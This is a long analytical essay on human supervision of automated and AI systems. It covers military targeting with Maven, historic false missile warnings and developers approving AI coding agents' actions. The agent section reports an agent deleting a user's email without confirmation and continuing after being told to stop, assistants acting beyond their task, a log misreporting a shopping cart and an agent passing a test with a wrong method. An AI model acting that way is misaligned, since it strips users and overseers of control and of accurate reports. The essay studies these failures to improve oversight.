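Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They knew how the military normally chooses targets, and they inferred much of what they said about Minab from that. For example, they said the base "would have been" a target selected in advance. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

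Later statements also cast doubt on the claim that AI mattered little for fixed targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets and help choose weapons. An old database entry does no harm until someone puts it on a list for attack, so if Maven moved this building up the list, AI played a part in the strike even though people had made the original error.

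In September, Bloomberg reported a different view from officials involved in the military's unpublished inquiry. They listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter openly campaigns against the Trump administration, and its headline overstates AI's role, because overreliance on AI was one of four causes the officials listed and the Pentagon had published no finding. But Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Semafor's because they had worked on the inquiry, which interviewed service members involved in the strike.

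"Overreliance on AI" could mean that staff skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Erfan's summary suggests this reading by describing the system as doing "work that used to take human analysts hours". The phrase could also mean that commanders took on more targets than their staff could examine because Maven made that possible. That would be a decision about pace, and it could have happened without anyone trusting a wrong output.

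The March and September accounts can both be true. People left a wrong entry in the database, and reliance on AI may have made people less likely to check it before the attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, takes roughly this position. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and warned in Semafor of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

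### Why this was not simple deference

If CNN is right, commanders did not act on a correct warning from a machine, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to a machine that is wrong. More scepticism towards computers would not have helped, and might have made the warnings easier to dismiss.

According to CNN's sources, the commanders thought that acting on the warnings would take too long. The sources do not say that the commanders thought the warnings were false, which is the more usual reason for missing an alarm. Air Inter, for example, rejected ground proximity warnings because early versions had so often given false alarms. In this respect the commanders resemble the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets while expecting about one in ten to be wrong.

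Staff relied on a wrong database entry, but this was automation bias only in a loose sense, because people had typed in the entry and the database stored it without recommending an attack. If Bloomberg's sources are also right, the strike involved both too much reliance on one piece of software and too little attention to warnings from another, or possibly from the same one. The New Arab does not say whether the alerts came from Maven.

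Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United Nations called the strike a war crime, according to a Hindi-language report by the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026). Such legal findings do not settle the psychological question of whether the people involved trusted Maven too much.

### The unpublished inquiry

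According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States had probably hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. One official said that the separate inquiry was meant to replace this stage, while another of Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

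A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held back. An unnamed American official told Cohen that the delay was needed to examine the events further. Only a handful of officers could see the findings from the interviews, although these could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid a second mistake. The Israeli army had similarly lost a way to find its errors when it stopped assessing strikes on junior militants.

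In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report before 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States had hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, came closer to admitting it when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

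### More AI, and more checks on it

The military responded partly by giving AI a larger role in checking targets. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for updating old targets before a strike.

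These changes address a real gap. A flag that shows a playground beside a supposed naval building gives a commander a much better reason to stop than a note that the file is old. Public sources are also independent of the DIA's database, so they can contradict it. But Maven cannot correct that database, and the wrong entry could still mislead anyone who uses it elsewhere. Better flags also won't help much if commanders can still bypass them when in a hurry. The stricter rules for refreshing targets may matter more, if commanders cannot waive them.

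In July, three members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check could have failed at Minab, because a commander could have used the DIA's database, a non-AI source that listed the building as military. The second source has to be recent and independent of the first, whether or not AI produced it.

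On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing on the subject (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was listed as representing the military, so the hearing was better suited to debating policy than to establishing what happened at Minab.

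Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more military point of view, arguing that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. Summers therefore recommends that they redesign oversight, starting by agreeing which judgements must remain human, and use AI to improve checking as well as targeting.

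### Maven's early use in Somalia

The hope behind the new checks is that AI will make strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, a study published by Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the United States first brought Maven to Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm.

American special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, a date Shabibi takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Developers had already trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The official in charge of integrating Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

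The Pentagon has not disclosed how many strikes used Maven, so outside researchers can compare the periods before and after it arrived, but not strikes with and without it. The rise could also have come from changes in the rules for strikes, the number of strikes, or how thoroughly people recorded deaths. The study is stronger evidence that Maven did not visibly reduce civilian harm than that it increased it.

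Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is correct, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal mistake was concluding that the people in it were fighters.

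Early Maven searched drone video for people and vehicles. It did not choose among buildings that had been in a database for years, so even a clear result from Somalia would be weak evidence about how the 2026 system affects strikes like the one in Minab.

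## Cases in which people rejected the machine's judgment

In the war that began with the strike on Minab, the American military caught a wrong AI-assisted report just before acting on it. Officers also rejected false nuclear warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983. But people are sometimes wrong to overrule a machine. In 2002, 71 people died after an airliner's crew disregarded a correct command from a collision-avoidance system.

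### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident, for CNN, in September.

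Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were already in the air. Officials looked into the report only after that, and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded.

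CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. CNN also did not say where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The case shows that a late check can work, but Keating points out that the public does not know how officials discovered the error.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who made a commission error, better than the officials who received the report. The officials seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved, and the report's standard format gave them no reason to suspect it.

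### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, analyses data from satellites and radars and sends the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's and, in 1979, that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. On 9 November that year, the screens showed a massive Soviet attack.

The false alarm came from a simulated attack that had got into the live warning computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. Press reports said an employee had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its computers, and the simulated attack somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce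 the exact fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Meanwhile, officers compared the display with the sensors. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, forwarded in Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers noticed such inconsistencies within about a minute and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

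The false warnings of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random.

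At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Missile counts kept appearing and disappearing for half an hour. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

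Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong:

- No satellite or radar had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving different numbers.

The first check was quick because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's count. It was also independent, because the faulty chip affected neither the satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, nor the radars, which track the missile itself.

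NORAD installed a software fix, but it failed to stop the false data when the fault recurred on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again, and officers again rejected the warning.

Sources disagree about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A test would have weakened their best evidence that the warnings were false, because the satellites would have detected real launches.

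People further from the sensors depended on those officers. In a well-known story, an assistant phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when the assistant phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. The hour fits June, but the story also involves exercise tapes, which fit November.

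### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight Oko reported an American missile launch, and then four more, but Petrov judged the reports to be a false alarm.

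According to Physics Today, Stanislav Petrov later said he judged the 1983 Soviet satellite warning false mainly because the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

The radar could not have detected missiles until minutes after their launch, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the satellites were there to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide whether to react. Waiting for the radar would have used up those minutes. Petrov therefore had to base his first judgement on the number of missiles reported and his doubts about Oko.

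Hypothetical figures can illustrate Petrov's argument from the number of missiles. Suppose that one in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, and that one in five false alarms would show about that many. Five missiles would then be 20 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. But the Soviet Union also feared a strike aimed at its leaders and control systems, which might have needed fewer missiles. If one in ten real attacks would begin with about five, that number would be only twice as likely in a false alarm. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it did not prove that the alarm was false.

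Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov was supposed to do with the warning. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, says his orders were to pass it up the chain of command, and Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, also says his job was to alert his superiors. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* calls him "the first line of interpretation", which suggests his job included judging the warning. Both could be true if he had to report warnings with his own assessment.

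The US National Park Service notes that people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear attack. No one knows what his superiors would have done with the warning. They too might have waited for radar to confirm it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying towards each other at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one was a Russian airliner carrying 69 people and the other a cargo plane with two pilots. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

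The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then told them to climb. One of the crew pointed out that it said "climb", but another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, obeyed a TCAS command to descend, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists 71 deaths.

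The controller's instruction might have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, but he did not know what TCAS had told the two crews. The Russian crew never reported their command, and the cargo crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision, according to the times in Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

The Russian crew had no clear rule telling them to obey TCAS. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS, but also notes that the system's guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably take that to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS command takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

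Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre, but they no longer have to choose between two instructions in the last half-minute. Bainbridge had recommended a similar approach for failures that unfold within seconds.

### Why some checks held

| Case | Time | Independent evidence | Knowledge of the system | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 and 1980 warnings | Minutes | Satellites and radars, available at once | Officers knew what a real attack should look like | Bombers might not escape a real attack |
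| Petrov | Minutes | Radar, after a delay | He doubted the satellites | Less time for leaders to respond |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | Probably the intelligence behind the report | Officials seem not to have known about the chatbot | Unknown, though they could probably have boarded later |
| Überlingen | About half a minute | A controller unaware of the TCAS commands | The crew had no clear rule on which to obey | A collision |

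More time helps, but time alone does not explain why some people caught errors and others did not. In 1979 officers saw that something was wrong within about a minute, roughly as long as the Patriot crew may have had before firing on the Tornado. The commanders at Minab had far longer and still did not have the old intelligence checked.

Access to independent evidence explains more of the difference between these cases. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could see at once that no sensor supported the warning, whereas the Patriot crew had no data link to other radars. But at Überlingen, the second source of information was out of date. Evidence that contradicts the machine helps only if it is better than the machine's own evidence, or if people can safely wait while they find out which is right.

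The officers and Petrov also knew what a real attack should look like, so they could doubt the warning without knowing what had gone wrong inside the computer. Patriot crews, by contrast, had little training in spotting false alarms.

SAC could also start its bombers' engines instead of attacking or waiting. This protected the bombers if the warning was real, and crews could switch the engines off if it was not. The officer who ordered a Patriot battery's launchers to ready in 2003 may have intended a similar precaution, but the battery fired automatically. SAC's precaution still carried some risk. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, an official could not rule it out. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

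A correct judgement also has to reach someone who can act on it. In 1988, the commander of USS Sides decided that the approaching airliner was no threat, but he did not tell the crew of USS Vincennes.

### Why lists of disasters cannot give a failure rate

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 "missile display conferences" between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. These were calls in which the command posts discussed a sensor reading or a change to the sensors. Only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. The command posts held four higher-level conferences in that time, and had never held the final kind, which brings in the president. Few people would have heard of these conferences if the press had not reported the false alarms.

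Computer faults were even less well documented. NORAD's spokesmen said its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. The public did not learn of a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, wrote that failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. GAO's testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, also says false events had not stopped.

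This creates a selection problem. A supervisor who approves a serious error may cause a disaster that investigators study for years, while one who catches an error usually just carries on working. Suppose that the public hears of every error a supervisor approves but only one in 50 of those a supervisor catches. For every 1,000 machine errors, the public record would look like this:

| Errors approved | Errors caught | Catches the public hears of | Failures as a share of known cases |
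|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 990 | about 20 | 34% |
| 50 (5%) | 950 | 19 | 72% |
| 200 (20%) | 800 | 16 | 93% |

Supervisors who catch 95% of errors would therefore seem to miss most of them. Calculating the first column from the last requires knowing what share of the catches became public. If that share were 40% instead of 2%, a record with 71% failures would mean that supervisors missed half the errors.

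The record can also be biased toward cases in which people caught the machine's error. Some failures stay hidden, as when the Israeli army stopped assessing its strikes on junior targets, and dramatic catches attract more attention than others. Petrov is famous, but the officers at the Patriot battery that held fire on a friendly jet in 2003 are known mainly because a reporter investigated the shootdown of another jet flying with it.

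The nuclear cases are also limited because every attack warning people rejected was false. An officer who dismissed every warning without checking the sensors would also have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data like that of June 1980, and Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. No real attack came, so these cases cannot show whether people would have recognised one.

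Experimenters avoid most of these problems by planting the errors themselves, as Skitka did, so they know what share of them people miss. To estimate the same rate in a workplace, an organisation would need to record the errors its supervisors catch and thoroughly recheck a random sample of the outputs they approve.

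## Human approval of actions by AI agents

NORAD and the other command posts held about seven missile conferences a day. A software developer working with an AI agent may decide on dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Much of the data on how people approve an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Some of the pages that report this data argue for a product that replaces human approval with an automated check.

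### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The work then follows a loop:

1. The AI model proposes an action, such as changing a file or running a command.
2. The program around the model compares the action with the user's settings.
3. If the settings require approval, the program shows a permission prompt and waits.
4. The user approves or refuses.
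5. The program carries out an approved action and gives the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

Claude Code's original default mode used management by consent. The user had to approve every file change and every shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task in this mode and walk away. Agents that operate a web browser can also ask the user to approve actions. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, does so only before actions it cannot reverse.

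Users can also approve whole classes of action in advance. In Claude Code they can click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows certain commands, or bypass the prompts altogether. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. In auto mode, a second AI model allows or blocks riskier actions.

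### Mistaking which permissions are in force

Someone who uses several of these settings can lose track of which one applies, much as the crew of Flight 148 may have lost track of their autopilot's mode. Suppose a Claude Code user, tired of approval prompts, wrote a rule allowing any command that starts with "python". Python is a programming language, so the rule lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

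| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to run a Python program |
|---|---|
| Auto mode | The second AI model checks it first |
| Manual approval | It runs at once, because of the old rule |
| Prompts bypassed | It runs at once |

A careful user might switch from auto mode to manual approval before risky work, expecting to see every command, but the switch would remove the only check on Python programs. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to have this effect.

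People can also mistake an instruction to an agent for a restriction that the software enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but nothing in the software forced it to wait. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and carried on when told to stop.

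Sarter and Woods measured how often pilots make such mistakes, but nobody seems to have done the same for agent users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that agent users make them too. In its survey of 115 software practitioners, 73% believed they fully understood what agents did, but some of its 18 interviewees were unsure how tools like Claude Code decide when to ask for permission.

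### How often users approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

People's own accounts suggest that they read many permission requests only lightly. Of the people who answered the questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

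Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a code review can miss the harm.

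Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a bad sign for plans that rely on warning users, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

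### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. But it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. The rejected plans are also inconclusive, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design.

To tell whether people are rubber-stamping requests, we need to know how many requests were bad and how many of those people approved. At an approval rate of 97%, users approve 970 of every 1,000 requests and reject 30. The table shows what this rate could mean for different numbers of bad requests.

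| Bad requests per 1,000 | Fewest that users could have approved | Most that users could have approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 100 |

Users who approve 97% of requests must be approving some bad ones if more than 3% of requests are bad. Otherwise, they could be catching all of the bad requests or none.

Accident reports show how approval fails but not how often, because they leave out the errors that people caught. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

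### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands from a coding agent. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

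The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The result supports the product Anthropic was promoting, so other researchers should repeat the experiment. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

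The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Some of this drop could come from differences between people, since those who click quickly get through more prompts. The drop is also consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it.

Researchers studied habituation to computer security warnings long before people used AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite work showing that repeated exposure to such warnings can reduce attention, and that Android users paid limited attention to apps' permission requests and often did not understand them. How people respond also depends on what a warning says and how it looks. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt's field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users clicked past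 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's.

Bad requests made up a much larger share of the prompts in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and shopping for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because people find common targets more easily than rare ones, though the tasks and participants were also very different.

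Another group first set their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved most of the resulting prompts, and 60% of the excess actions went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages. Many travellers would welcome the phone call even if they had not asked for it, so the 40% figure overstates how often people approved something they would regret.

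### Reviewing work that looks finished

Permission prompts cover single actions, but users also have to judge the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

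Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Most of them had tried to check the code, as the table shows.

| How far participants got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something this particular task depended on | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors in different ways, one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

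In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent for a general check of its work might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. Most participants who missed such errors had made some effort, but they had not worked out what could be wrong.

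Participants were often confident when they missed errors, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the missed cases. People with better Python skills found more errors, but people with more experience of agents did not. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing the agent fail openly may also have helped for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people.

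*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* looks at an agent that searches the web and operates sites for the user. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, one participant ordered a pizza and side dishes through the agent. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held two.

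For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with this display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one.

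### A right number from the wrong method

An agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

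The team found the mistake because it also examined how the agent had reached its answer. Such checks take time. Passi and Singh describe another system, in which five agents worked together to find which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, so checking one simple answer would take roughly half an hour of reading.

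A quick check can catch some of an agent's errors but miss others. The lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks, and could see at a glance if they did not. But the plot would not show whether the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an error that can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

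Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly what it is doing and have real control over it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory whose staff were looking for failures, so it shows what a proper check involves but not how often ordinary users make one.

A supervisor can also contribute physical judgment that the agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes teams of agents that ran X-ray experiments with a scientist watching. The scientist detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third. These shares are low partly because the agents also corrected one another, which left fewer errors for the scientist to find. The agents mostly found problems in code and logs, while the scientist could tell when a result made no physical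 sense.

### What carries over from older machines

The volume of decisions is also a problem with AI agents, and a worse one. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a rate invented for illustration, and that each developer answers 100 prompts a day. A single developer would meet a dangerous prompt about once in 100 working days. A company with 1,000 developers would answer 100,000 prompts a day, far more decisions than any Patriot battery had to make. Ten of those prompts would be dangerous, and if the staff did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve eight or nine of them.

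Errors are also rare in single actions by AI agents, so a developer who reads 10,000 prompts to find one bad one could save time by skipping checks, like reviewers of other automated systems. Failures can be much more common in whole tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put this length at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model working at that limit fails half its tasks, so the reviewer's difficulty is recognising failures rather than staying alert for a rare one.

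An agent waits while a permission prompt is open, so a developer can take an hour to answer, whereas a Patriot crew had to decide before a missile arrived. The pressure on developers comes from wanting to get more done, which makes them more like the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets than the Patriot crews. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. But once a user turns the prompts off, an agent can act faster than anybody can follow, as happened to the researcher whose email an agent was deleting.

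### Where agents differ

An AI agent can explain in fluent prose why its next step is safe, whereas a Patriot console showed a label and some flight data without giving an argument for the label. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". The same problem can affect an automated reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the model that checks its actions, so that those messages cannot influence the model to approve something it should not. When its engineers included the messages and the results of earlier actions, the checker did worse. Research on older automation contains little evidence about this problem, because few of those machines could give arguments for their outputs.

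AI agents can also take a much wider range of actions than air-defence systems or autopilots. An air-defence officer decides whether to fire, and a pilot can in principle learn every mode of an autopilot. An agent that can write and run programs can do almost anything the computer can, so no training course can cover every request. Variety might keep people more alert than a stream of identical prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. But Wu and colleagues found that developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

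One approval can now cover a lot of work. A user who accepts a plan and turns off the approval prompts can only watch for trouble, like a pilot who has approved a whole flight path. METR's 27-hour figure is the time a task would take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner. But a reviewer may still need hours to check a day's worth of work. Many organisations give agents less autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

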